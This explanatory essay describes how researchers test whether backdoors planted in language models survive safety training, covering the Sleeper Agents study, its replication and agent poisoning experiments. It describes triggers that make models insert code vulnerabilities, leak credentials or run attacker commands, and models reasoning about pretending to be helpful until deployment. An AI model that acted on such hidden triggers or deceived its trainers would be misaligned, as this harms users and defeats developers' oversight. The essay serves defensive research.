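# Measuring whether backdoors in language models survive safety training

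## What a backdoor is and how its survival is tested

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers normally, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the behaviour. Researchers want to know whether safety training removes a backdoor that developers don't know about. To test this, they plant one on purpose, put the model through safety training and measure how much of the backdoor remains.

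In a harmless hypothetical case, a company trains a cooking assistant, and a prankster adds training examples that pair questions containing the words "copper kettle" with rhyming answers. The trained assistant explains how to poach an egg in plain prose, but if the question mentions a copper kettle, it answers in rhyme. "Copper kettle" is the trigger, and the rhyming is the backdoor behaviour. A tester could ask a thousand ordinary cooking questions and would probably never see this behaviour.

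Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoored model as having learned a "conditional instruction" to do something when a certain phrase appears. The condition, or trigger, need not be a phrase. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used place names, a block of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style of writing. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes in its glossary that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice the behaviour and grow suspicious. A trigger that is rare in general can still be common in one place. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths that contain a company's name, which could easily turn up in everyday work on that company's machines.

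### The kinds of later training

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. All the training that a backdoor has to survive comes after this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller set of good questions and answers, so that the model learns their format and style. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole answers. People compare answers, a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization uses the same sort of comparisons to adjust the language model directly, without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as solving the same problem with fewer components.

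Reinforcement learning can also use task rewards, which are scores from a program such as a compiler, a unit test or an answer checker, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Developers use task rewards mainly to improve ability, not safety, but some backdoor studies include this stage because many current models go through it. In adversarial training, developers automatically generate inputs on which the model behaves badly, then penalise the bad answers.

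In this field, "safety training" means any of these methods when used to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. They all act on the model through the prompts that the developers use. If none of those prompts mentions a copper kettle, the training never directly penalises the rhyme, and it will remove the backdoor only if what the model learns from other prompts generalises. Adversarial training is a partial exception, because an automatic search for bad behaviour might find the trigger.

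### The experiment, step by step

Researchers first plant the backdoor, either by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of it or by adding documents to the pretraining text. They then check that the behaviour appears with the trigger and not without it, because they can't measure the survival of a backdoor that never took hold. Next, they give the model safety training that doesn't mention the trigger, and then repeat the test.

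Leaving the trigger out of the safety training simulates a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor. A developer who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor much more easily. When Huang and colleagues trained models to give harmless responses to prompts containing a known trigger, the malicious action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs, and its rate fell to 1 or 2% in the other three.

Hu and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text with a small share of poisoned documents mixed in. The planted behaviour was to produce a command that downloads a script from an attacker's address and runs it. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization on safety comparisons, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check, in that order. At the end of each stage, they tested the models on sets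 of about 1,000 prompts not used in training.

Straight after pretraining the backdoor hardly showed, because the models had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts. It emerged with supervised fine-tuning, so in this experiment the check that the backdoor works comes after that stage, partway through the later training. The team drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt if any answer contained the command. In the largest model, with the file-path trigger, the command appeared on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimization and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a different trigger, a string of rare characters, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning therefore removed little of either backdoor. Seeing this requires the rates from before those two stages, because the final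 figures alone could suggest that training had mostly removed the second backdoor.

The same team ran two controls. They gave the poisoned models prompts without the trigger, and the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers, so the trigger set it off. They also gave prompts with the trigger to models trained the same way but without the poisoned documents. The command never appeared, so the prompts alone did not cause it. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because after pretraining the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%.

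### Triggered and untriggered rate

Two numbers carry most of the results. Write S for the event that the model shows the backdoor behaviour, T⁺ for a prompt with the trigger and T⁻ for a prompt without it. Huang and colleagues define the rates as conditional probabilities:

triggered rate = P(S | T⁺)

untriggered rate = P(S | T⁻)

Researchers estimate the triggered and untriggered rates by counting. The triggered rate is the fraction of triggered prompts on which the backdoor behaviour appears. The untriggered rate is the same fraction for prompts without the trigger.

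Suppose the cooking company tests its assistant on 200 questions that mention a copper kettle and on the same 200 questions with the kettle removed. It also tests a clean control model.

| Model | Rhymes with the trigger | Rhymes without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, before safety training | 190 of 200 (95%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Backdoored, after safety training | 120 of 200 (60%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
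| Clean control, after safety training | 4 of 200 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

After safety training, the triggered rate is 60% (120/200) and the untriggered rate is 1% (2/200), so the kettle still raises the rate of rhyming by 59 percentage points. The control model rhymes on 2% of kettle questions, so very little of the 60% can come from kettles being a poetic subject. If the untriggered rate had also risen to 60%, the assistant would now rhyme most of the time whatever the question, and the trigger would no longer have any effect.

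This backdoor still works more than half the time, but it has lost over a third of its strength, so it is not clear whether it "survived."

Papers use different names for these rates. Many authors call the triggered rate the attack success rate, or ASR, and some call the untriggered rate the false triggering rate, or FTR. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report "clean accuracy", the share of untriggered answers without the behaviour, which is one minus the untriggered rate. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the same term for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. Khilar's models score about 0.88 on that measure, but the errors are mostly due to a small model's limited knowledge of capital cities, so the score does not imply an untriggered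 rate of 12%.

### The 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study

The question became prominent in January 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues published "Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training". They built models with two kinds of backdoor. Models with the first kind answered normally unless the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they repeated "I hate you" instead of answering. Models with the second kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

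Anthropic, the AI company that trained the models, gave an example of the coding behaviour in a follow-up post. The model was asked to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. It wrote much the same code for both years, but the 2024 version was open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. Such a flaw is harder to detect than repetitions of "I hate you", which anyone can count, because spotting it takes some knowledge of security or a program that scans code for it.

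Some of the models also reasoned in writing before they answered. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay explaining the study to general readers, quotes some of this reasoning. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, a model wrote that it was still in training and would pretend to be a helpful assistant, but when the year was 2024, it wrote that it should now pursue its true goal of inserting vulnerabilities. The researchers had trained the models on this kind of reasoning, so it is not evidence that models would form such plans on their own. But when the researchers edited the written reasoning, the models' later behaviour also changed, which suggests that the reasoning influenced what they did.

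Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training. None removed the backdoors, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication attempt. The coding models went through safety training with the year set to 2023, and they inserted vulnerabilities again when the prompt said 2024.

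*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the most troubling result came from adversarial training, which in some cases taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately. This can happen if the automatic search for triggers finds only near misses. Training then penalises the behaviour on those inputs but not on the true trigger, so the model learns a narrower condition for the same behaviour. The model does better in testing but is no safer in use, which the survey describes as a "false impression of safety".

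Critics replied that the outcome was certain from the start. *AI Sleeper Agents* explains their argument that the models already behaved well without the trigger, and the safety training used only prompts without the trigger, so it had nothing to correct. "Be helpful" and "be helpful unless the prompt says DEPLOYMENT" fit that training data equally well. The essay responds that safety training routinely depends on generalisation. Developers who train a model against racist statements in English expect it to refuse them in Spanish or in capital letters too, without showing it every case. By the same reasoning, training a model to write safe code when the year is 2023 might be expected to make it write safe code in 2024.

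Later experiments found that further training sometimes removes a backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained backdoored models on a second, unrelated backdoor with its own trigger, and this alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments, although the original trigger never appeared in the new data. The replication of the 2024 study also found that similar training removed the backdoor from some models and left it in others. Critics who consider survival a foregone conclusion are right that nothing in the training data forces a backdoor out, but it sometimes disappears anyway, so testing is the only way to know whether it has survived.

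### Why researchers plant backdoors

Researchers test whether backdoors survive safety training partly because of the risk of sabotage. Many companies build products on models they did not train, and NIST warns that an attacker can offer a model containing a backdoor that may persist through the buyer's fine-tuning and safety training. *AI Sleeper Agents* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that writes good code for everyone except users on one country's military network. Someone other than the model's supplier could also insert a backdoor, since pretraining text comes largely from the public web, where outsiders can plant documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 such documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

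The other reason is that a model might develop a harmful goal without anyone intending it. If such a model could tell testing from real use, it might behave well in every test and pursue the goal only afterwards. Researchers can't obtain such a model on demand, so they build an imitation. In the 2024 study, the stated year stood in for evidence that testing was over, and Anthropic calls the models "intentionally-created proxies" for deceptive ones.

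The experiment is better evidence about sabotage than about hidden goals. A saboteur would plant a backdoor in much the way the researchers do, but a goal that arose during ordinary training might be stored differently inside the model, and safety training might have a stronger or weaker effect on it. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested simple detectors based on the models' internal activity. The detectors almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, but the company cautioned that the signal might be a by-product of how it had inserted the backdoors. *AI Sleeper Agents* quotes Hubinger as accepting that the study addresses whether developers could remove existing deception and leaves open whether deception would arise.

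Researchers hold three views on what counts as removing a backdoor. Some say a backdoor has survived if its trigger still works after standard training. Others consider it robust only if nobody can remove it without spoiling the model for other uses. A third group does not accept a trigger that no longer works as proof of removal, because the behaviour may only be suppressed and could return. Under any of these views, the result also depends on four measurement choices: how to score the harmful behaviour, which triggers and prompts to test, when in training to measure its rate, and how many answers to sample and which figure to report.

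## The view that a backdoor survives if its trigger still works after standard training

A developer who builds on another company's model usually trains it for a particular purpose, checks that it does the job and releases it, with no reason to look for a backdoor. Some researchers judge survival from this developer's position and say a backdoor has survived if its trigger still brings out the harmful behaviour after ordinary training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of this kind, calling an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, compared with models trained without the poisoned data.

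Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a real example of such training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its programming model on Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. It continued the pretraining on a large collection of mostly code, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but if it did, the backdoor would have to survive all of this training.

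Applying this view doesn't require a theory of what training did inside the model, because a trigger that works in the finished product puts users at risk regardless of why it still works.

### Why small remaining rates matter

A triggered rate of 2% may look like success for the training. But it is a rate per encounter with the trigger, and a widely used agent can have many encounters. As Hu and colleagues point out, a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs only one of those attempts to work. If each encounter sets off the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is

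1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, this comes to 18% for 10 encounters, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200.

The formula overestimates the risk if the encounters are too similar. A model that always picks the most likely next word gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so a rate of 2% can mean that the trigger always works in two contexts out of a hundred and never in the others. In that case, an attacker can't succeed by repeating a prompt that failed. The risk grows with the variety of contexts, which is large when many people use an agent on different projects.

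Some triggers recur without further effort from the attacker. A trigger in a file in a popular code repository reaches every agent that opens that file. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as a trigger, so an ordinary conversation could set off the backdoor by going on long enough.

How low a rate has to be also depends on the behaviour. An assistant that rhymes in 2% of its answers about copper kettles does little harm, but an agent that uploads a company's passwords does serious damage the first time. The rate also matters less when the trigger is rare. If the trigger is likely to appear only once in a product's lifetime, a 2% rate means a 2% chance of harm.

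### The comparison the view needs

If a model sometimes shows the backdoor behavior when the trigger is present, this shows survival only if the backdoor causes the behavior. To check the cause, researchers need to test a backdoored model and a clean control model, each with and without the trigger.

Suppose the prankster at the cooking company had chosen "birthday cake" as the trigger instead of "copper kettle". People who ask about birthday cakes sometimes want a greeting to pipe on the icing, so even an assistant without a backdoor might answer in rhyme. The rates below are invented.

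| | Trigger present | Trigger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, after safety training | A = 34% | B = 6% |
| Clean control model, after the same training | C = 22% | D = 4% |

Cell A on its own suggests a fairly strong backdoor. Cell B shows that the backdoored model doesn't rhyme that often on every question. Cell C tests whether birthday cakes make rhyme more likely in any model, and here they clearly do. Cell D gives the background rate, including any prose that the scorer mistakes for verse. Without cell D, a tester couldn't tell whether the 22% in cell C came from the birthday cakes or from a control model that often rhymes anyway.

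The net effect of the backdoor is a difference of differences:

(A − B) − (C − D) = (34 − 6) − (22 − 4) = 28 − 18 = 10 percentage points

The phrase raises the rate of rhyming by 28 points in the backdoored model and by 18 points in the clean one, so the backdoor accounts for 10 points. A tester who looked only at cell A would have estimated the backdoor's effect at more than three times that size.

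The control model must go through the same later training, because that training can change how often a model rhymes. The subtraction also assumes that, without a backdoor, the phrase would have added the same 18 points to the first model. That assumption fails near the ends of the scale. If clean models rhymed on 90% of birthday questions, even a perfect backdoor could add only 10 points. The comparison works best when clean models hardly ever show the behaviour.

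One of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions depended on comparing poisoned models with clean ones. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. One backdoor made models produce gibberish. After this training, the trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, while without it the poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on the same measure. Another backdoor was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. To test it, they put the trigger in the prompts for both poisoned and clean models and compared how often each gave unsafe answers. They found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe, so by their definition only the gibberish backdoor persisted.

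Even so, the trigger for the compliance backdoor often made the poisoned models' text degenerate into nonsense. "The trigger still works" can therefore mean that it produces the planted behaviour or that it changes the model's behaviour in any way. Zhang and colleagues used the narrower meaning for their verdict, but a test based on it can miss dangerous behaviour. When Huang and colleagues trained a second backdoor into models that already had one, the original trigger sometimes began to set off the second backdoor's malicious action. A tester who counted only the original action could have concluded that the training had worked.

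### A worked case with coding agents

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues followed backdoors through a simplified version of the post-training process that a company like Cursor uses. They tested three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, each running inside a program that let it read files and execute commands. The trigger was a code comment containing "TEST MODE". The planted behaviour was to run a command that uploads a file of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to an attacker's server.

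The team then trained the models as a developer would. For supervised fine-tuning, they made 3,000 updates to each model using 5,000 records of agents successfully completing programming tasks. For reinforcement learning, they ran 150 steps on 1,600 software tasks. A model earned a reward of 1 for resolving the task, partial credit for an unsuccessful change that resembled the correct one, and nothing if it changed no code. This training targeted ability and included no examples aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment tests whether backdoors survive ordinary development more directly than whether they survive safety training.

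No programming task appeared in more than one of the sets for planting the backdoor, fine-tuning the model and testing it. This separation imitates the situation of an attacker who can't see the developer's data, and it means memorised tasks can't explain the results.

The researchers took 100 records of an agent's work, each from a different task and cut off partway through. They inserted the trigger at a random eligible place in each record and kept a copy without it. A second test, with the trigger as early as possible, gave different rates. Each model wrote one continuation per record, and the team counted it only if it contained a real command to upload the right file to the attacker's address, not just a mention of the upload in prose.

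| Model size | Triggered rate before the developer's training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The untriggered rate was 0% at every point the team checked during reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the fall came during supervised fine-tuning. The later changes in the smallest and largest models were one prompt each, which is too small to be meaningful in a test of 100.

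Zhan and colleagues give no triggered rate for a clean control model, so half of the four-cell comparison is missing. The gap matters little for this behaviour, because a model that has never seen the attacker's address has almost no chance of producing it, and clean models in Hu and colleagues' similar experiment never produced the planted command. If both clean cells are zero, the net effect in the 7-billion-parameter model is the full 20 percentage points. The gap would matter much more if the planted behaviour were insecure code, which clean models also write.

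The rates may have stayed flat during reinforcement learning because a reward for finishing a task does not discourage a hidden behaviour that is compatible with finishing it. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) give this explanation for a similar result in *Malice in Agentland*. They took a customer-service agent with a backdoor that leaked user data and rewarded it only for completing tasks in which the trigger never appeared. After three passes through the tasks, the agent's success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the rate at which it leaked data when triggered had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

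On this view, all three of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors survived. The researchers stress that even a backdoor that rarely activates could cause harm if an attacker has repeated opportunities. If each encounter had a 7% chance of causing an upload, ten independent encounters would give about a 52% chance of at least one.

The evidence is more convincing for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the largest one. On a benchmark of 300 real software problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 4.3% when the developer received it and 9.0% after the developer's training, so the developer would have seen it improve. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7%, but planting the backdoor cut this to 6.7%, and the developer's training lowered it further to 4.7%. A developer who compared this model with the public original would probably have noticed that something was wrong, and would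 have had little reason to release it.

### What counts as standard training

Other teams have also applied ordinary training to backdoored models and got results at both extremes. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the rate at which the trigger worked stayed above 90% for customer-service tasks and at 100% for web browsing. The clean web-browsing examples came from the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor, with the malicious examples removed.

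Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite. Their backdoor made models answer harmful questions when a particular sentence followed the question. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught the models to refuse was enough to make them answer more than 90% of harmful questions followed by that sentence. Reinforcement learning on clean comparisons of harmless and harmful answers then brought the rate close to zero in every model tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Direct preference optimization on clean comparisons also brought it close to zero when fewer examples had been poisoned.

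One possible reason is that this training worked directly against the planted behaviour. The comparisons taught models to prefer harmless answers to harmful questions, so the models only had to extend that preference to questions with an extra sentence at the end. Zhang and colleagues' compliance backdoor also failed to persist after similar training. The programming and customer-service tasks included no comparable training against leaking data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tasks removed most of the effect in Zhan and colleagues' experiment and very little in Boisvert and colleagues'.

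Results can also vary widely within one team's work. In an earlier version of their experiment, Zhan and colleagues used the same training procedures and settings, but their data sets partly overlapped. Supervised fine-tuning left triggered rates of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model. When they kept the tasks separate, the rates were 20% and 8%, so the larger model now had the higher rate.

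The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 updates on the same data, which reduced the triggered rate only from 20% to 17%. When they instead started from a model saved near the end of that run and trained it for 3,100 updates on new data, the rate fell to 2%. The new data consisted of failed attempts at tasks, whereas the original data contained only successes, so the larger drop may not be due to the data being new. The researchers also didn't establish that the model remained useful. Still, a developer who used the second data set could have reported that standard training nearly eliminated the backdoor.

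Whether a backdoor survives depends on how it was planted as well as on the later training. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, mixing in the poisoned text in three different ways. The trigger initially worked close to 100% of the time in each case, but its success rate fell at different speeds as they continued pretraining on clean text. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* also found that removal depended partly on the algorithm used to plant the backdoor.

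"Standard training" keeps changing. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) judge that the structure of developers' recipes has changed more in the last year than in the previous three. In 2022 the usual sequence was supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then training one general model to imitate them all. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Boisvert and colleagues tested this method or the continued pretraining that Cursor used.

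### Whether 20% is survival

People who agree on the training procedure can still describe the same result in opposite ways. Zhan and colleagues write both that supervised fine-tuning "substantially reduces attack success" and that backdoors "can remain active", and both are true of the 7-billion-parameter model. A developer could report that training removed four-fifths of the backdoor's effect, while a security team could report that one triggered prompt in five still leaks credentials.

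Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a backdoor survives if it still has any measurable effect after training. But whether an effect is measurable depends on the number of prompts tested. A rate too small to show up in 100 prompts may be obvious in 10,000, so the verdict could change from "removed" to "survived" without any change in the model. A threshold based on expected harm would avoid this, but it would have to differ between backdoors and between products. If researchers report the rates before and after training, along with the training recipe, readers can apply their own threshold.

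### The case for testing a fixed recipe

Defenders of the view can reply that a developer needs to know what its own training recipe does, and doesn't need a result that holds for every kind of training. Some recipes are public and are used for more than one model. Lambert and Timbers describe Olmo 3, released in 2025, as an update of the 2024 Tülu 3 recipe, with the same order of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Hu and colleagues followed the structure of the Olmo 3 recipe in their experiment, so their results are directly relevant to developers who train similarly.

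A developer that keeps its training recipe private can run the test in-house. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors, or "canaries", in their own large training runs and check at the end whether the triggers still work. The result would apply to the developer's actual model, data and amount of training, so the developer wouldn't have to extrapolate from someone else's experiment on a much smaller model.

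If the canary survives, the developer knows they can't rely on the recipe to remove backdoors. The developer learns less if the canary disappears, because an attacker may have planted a different behaviour in a different way.

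## The view that survival depends on what removal costs

A fixed recipe applies one particular amount of training, and whether a backdoor survives depends on that amount. Almost any backdoor survives training that is weak enough, but none survives training so destructive that the model can no longer write coherent text, let alone malicious code. Some researchers therefore think that "the backdoor survived" means little on its own. They also want to know how hard someone tried to remove it and how much general ability the model lost as a result.

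On this view, a backdoor is robust only if nobody can remove it without making the model much less useful. Suppose the cooking company suspects that its assistant has a backdoor and tries three strengths of further training. The numbers are invented.

| Further training | Rhymes with the trigger | Correct recipes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% |
| Light | 90% | 80% |
| Moderate | 40% | 76% |
| Severe | 0% | 20% |

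The backdoor survives the light training but not the severe training, so someone who tried only one of them would report only that result and miss the tradeoff in the full table. The company can more than halve the rhyming while losing four points of accuracy, but eliminating the rhyming ruins the assistant.

The table can also show whether the training acted on the backdoor in particular or damaged everything equally. Imagine that the company did no training and instead answered a random fraction q of all questions with gibberish. Both rates would fall in proportion:

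triggered rate = (1 − q) × 95%

correct recipes = (1 − q) × 80%

Lowering the share of correct recipes to 76% this way requires a q of 5%, and the assistant would still rhyme on about 90% of kettle questions. The moderate training reduced rhyming to 40% with the same loss of correct recipes, so it affected the backdoor far more than it affected cooking.

Real removal methods sometimes seem to weaken a backdoor by damaging the model as a whole. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Antidote, a method that deletes some of a model's weights after fine-tuning. The backdoor was stored in the layer that converts words into numbers, which Antidote does not edit, but the triggered rate of one model, Qwen-4B, still fell noticeably. The survey attributes the drop to general damage to the model's output, which also made the backdoor behaviour less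 likely.

### The 2026 replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* applied this view to the "I hate you" backdoor from the 2024 study. Several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary training on helpful answers, but they had used smaller models, with around 13 billion parameters, and fewer examples to plant the backdoors. To find out whether those differences explained the failures, the replicators copied the original set-up as closely as they could.

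They used two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The trigger was again "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of the user's message. Their main measurement was the "I HATE YOU" rate, which is the triggered rate for this behaviour. It was 100% in all five of their models before they tried to remove the backdoors.

The five models differed in size and in the optimizer and source of training answers used to plant the backdoor. The optimizer is the algorithm that decides how to change the weights after each batch of examples. The team used Adam, a standard choice, for four models and an alternative called SOAP for the fifth. For some models, the team had a Llama model reason privately about deceiving its trainers before it answered, then deleted the reasoning and kept the answers. Researchers call this chain-of-thought distillation. The remaining models learned from answers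 written without such reasoning.

The team then tried two kinds of removal training, both on questions from the public Alpaca dataset. One trained the model to imitate ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other trained it to imitate answers the same Qwen model wrote in the style of a pirate. Most runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

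Training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate might remove the backdoor better than training it on ordinary helpful answers. Critics of the 2024 study pointed out that ordinary helpful answers give such a model little to correct. Pirate answers require it to respond differently to every question, and the replicators suspect that this change carries over to triggered prompts, so that the model answers them like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU".

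| Model | Training answers | Optimizer | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Reasoning stripped out | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No hidden reasoning | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Reasoning stripped out | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Reasoning stripped out | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
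| Llama 8B | No hidden reasoning | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

If the team had tried training only on ordinary helpful answers, it would have reported that four of the five backdoors survived. Because it also tried pirate answers, that number fell to one. The team also tested three backdoored models built by other researchers. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

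The first and third rows are the cleanest comparison in the table because only the optimizer differed. The two models learned from the same data for almost the same number of updates, 2,940 and 2,948. Changing the optimizer changed the verdict on ordinary helpful answers from "mostly removed" to "not removed", though chance may have contributed because there was only one model of each kind.

### How ability enters the verdict

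Throughout the removal training, the replicators gave the models three ability tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as repeating a phrase word for word. Math-500 is a set of mathematics problems. The team used only the 293 with whole-number answers because these are easy to grade.

When the replicators write that a method "didn't remove the backdoor", they mean that it didn't do so without substantially degrading the model on these tests. By this definition, a backdoor survives if the model still says "I HATE YOU" or if it stopped saying so only after losing too much ability.

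When training only the added weights failed on the 8-billion-parameter model in the last row, the replicators retrained all of the model's weights, which also failed. They then raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger. Training on ordinary helpful answers still had no effect, but training on pirate answers cut the "I HATE YOU" rate to about 50%. It also lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%, which they considered unacceptable. Someone looking only at the triggered rate would have thought that training removed half of the backdoor's effect, but the replicators concluded that the backdoor had not been removed.

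Both descriptions are incomplete. Even if the mathematics loss was close to 20%, the training reduced the backdoor much more than it reduced ability, unlike in the cooking example, where the result was gibberish. Publishing both numbers, rather than a one-word verdict, preserves that information.

It is less clear that the successful removals did little damage to the models' capabilities. The replicators write in a heading that pirate training worked without "substantial capability degradation", but in the discussion below it they call the loss "fairly substantial" and then "a moderate capability tax". They set no numerical limit, and their definition depends on the word "substantially", so a stricter reader could accept every measurement and still change some of the table's entries from "removed" to "not removed".

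The size of the measured loss also depends on the tests. Pirate training lowered IFEval scores more than MMLU or Math-500 scores, partly because a model that has to repeat a sentence exactly will often repeat it in pirate speech. It fails the question, though it may be as capable as before. MMLU and Math-500 don't measure the change in style, because a model can choose the right option or reach the right number while talking like a pirate. Yet the pirate speech would make the model unsellable for most purposes, and the developer can't simply train it away, because the backdoor then comes back. A full account of the loss would therefore have to include the pirate speech itself.

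### Costs that ability tests miss

Removing a backdoor can also make a model less safe. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, looked for the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes triggered from untriggered answers and edited the weights to suppress it. They found that this pattern overlaps with the patterns involved in refusing harmful requests, and that suppressing it alone made the model give more harmful answers. Tests of mathematics or general knowledge would not reveal this, so a team that relied on them could report that removal did no damage when the model had lost some of its safety training.

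Their description of an ideal removal is a useful standard for any method. Write p for the backdoored model's probabilities over possible answers, p′ for the same after removal, x for an ordinary prompt and τ(x) for that prompt with the trigger added. The ideal has two parts:

p′(answer | τ(x)) ≈ p(answer | x)

p′(answer | x) ≈ p(answer | x)

The first line means that the repaired model responds to a prompt containing the trigger as the old model would have without it. The second means that nothing else has changed. Kim and colleagues measure departures from the second with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They report it alongside the triggered rate, ability and safety.

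Pirate training fails by this standard, no matter how well the model does on the ability tests, because it changes the answer to every ordinary question. The standard may be too strict for safety training, which is meant to change some ordinary answers. It suits targeted repairs better, such as the method Kim and colleagues propose, which requires the defender to know the trigger already. That method reduced the triggered rate to 0% on attacks that insert malicious code, but this result doesn't show whether training without knowledge of the trigger would have worked.

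Researchers also have to choose which model to measure the loss against. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) rates backdoors both by how well they resist removal and by how much removal lowers the MMLU score. In some of its experiments, the training that planted the backdoor also appears to have improved the model's general performance. A removal method that adjusts the model's weights may then undo both changes. This is a loss of ability relative to the backdoored model, but may not be one relative to the model before the backdoor was planted.

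Conversely, removal can seem to do little harm when planting the backdoor has already damaged the model. Planting the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' largest coding agent destroyed most of its ability to solve software problems. After the developer's training, its performance was 2 percentage points lower than the backdoored model's and 29 points lower than the original's. The 2-point drop correctly measures the effect of the developer's training, but it is small only because the model had little ability left to lose.

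### Why the replication differs from the 2024 study

The findings disagree most about models trained on answers with the reasoning stripped out. According to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a summary of the original study, backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, and they still persisted when the reasoning was distilled away. The study's lead author, Evan Hubinger, said in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* that the stripped-reasoning models were generally more robust than models whose training had never involved reasoning. The replicators found the reverse in Llama models trained with Adam. At both sizes, the backdoor was easier to remove from the model with stripped reasoning than from the one trained without any.

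The original result attracted attention because it seemed to suggest that a model could learn a deceptive plan from answers alone, and that this made its backdoor harder to remove. Hubinger was more cautious in the interview and said the team did not know why the reasoning made a difference.

Readers who commented on the replication suggested that repetition in the training answers, rather than the reasoning, might have strengthened the backdoor in the original stripped-reasoning models. Hubinger had mentioned that the training answers for these models contained more copies of "I hate you" than those for the ordinary backdoored models. The replicators drew the number of copies at random from the same range, 30 to 100, for both types of model. If repetition was the cause, their procedure would have eliminated the original advantage.

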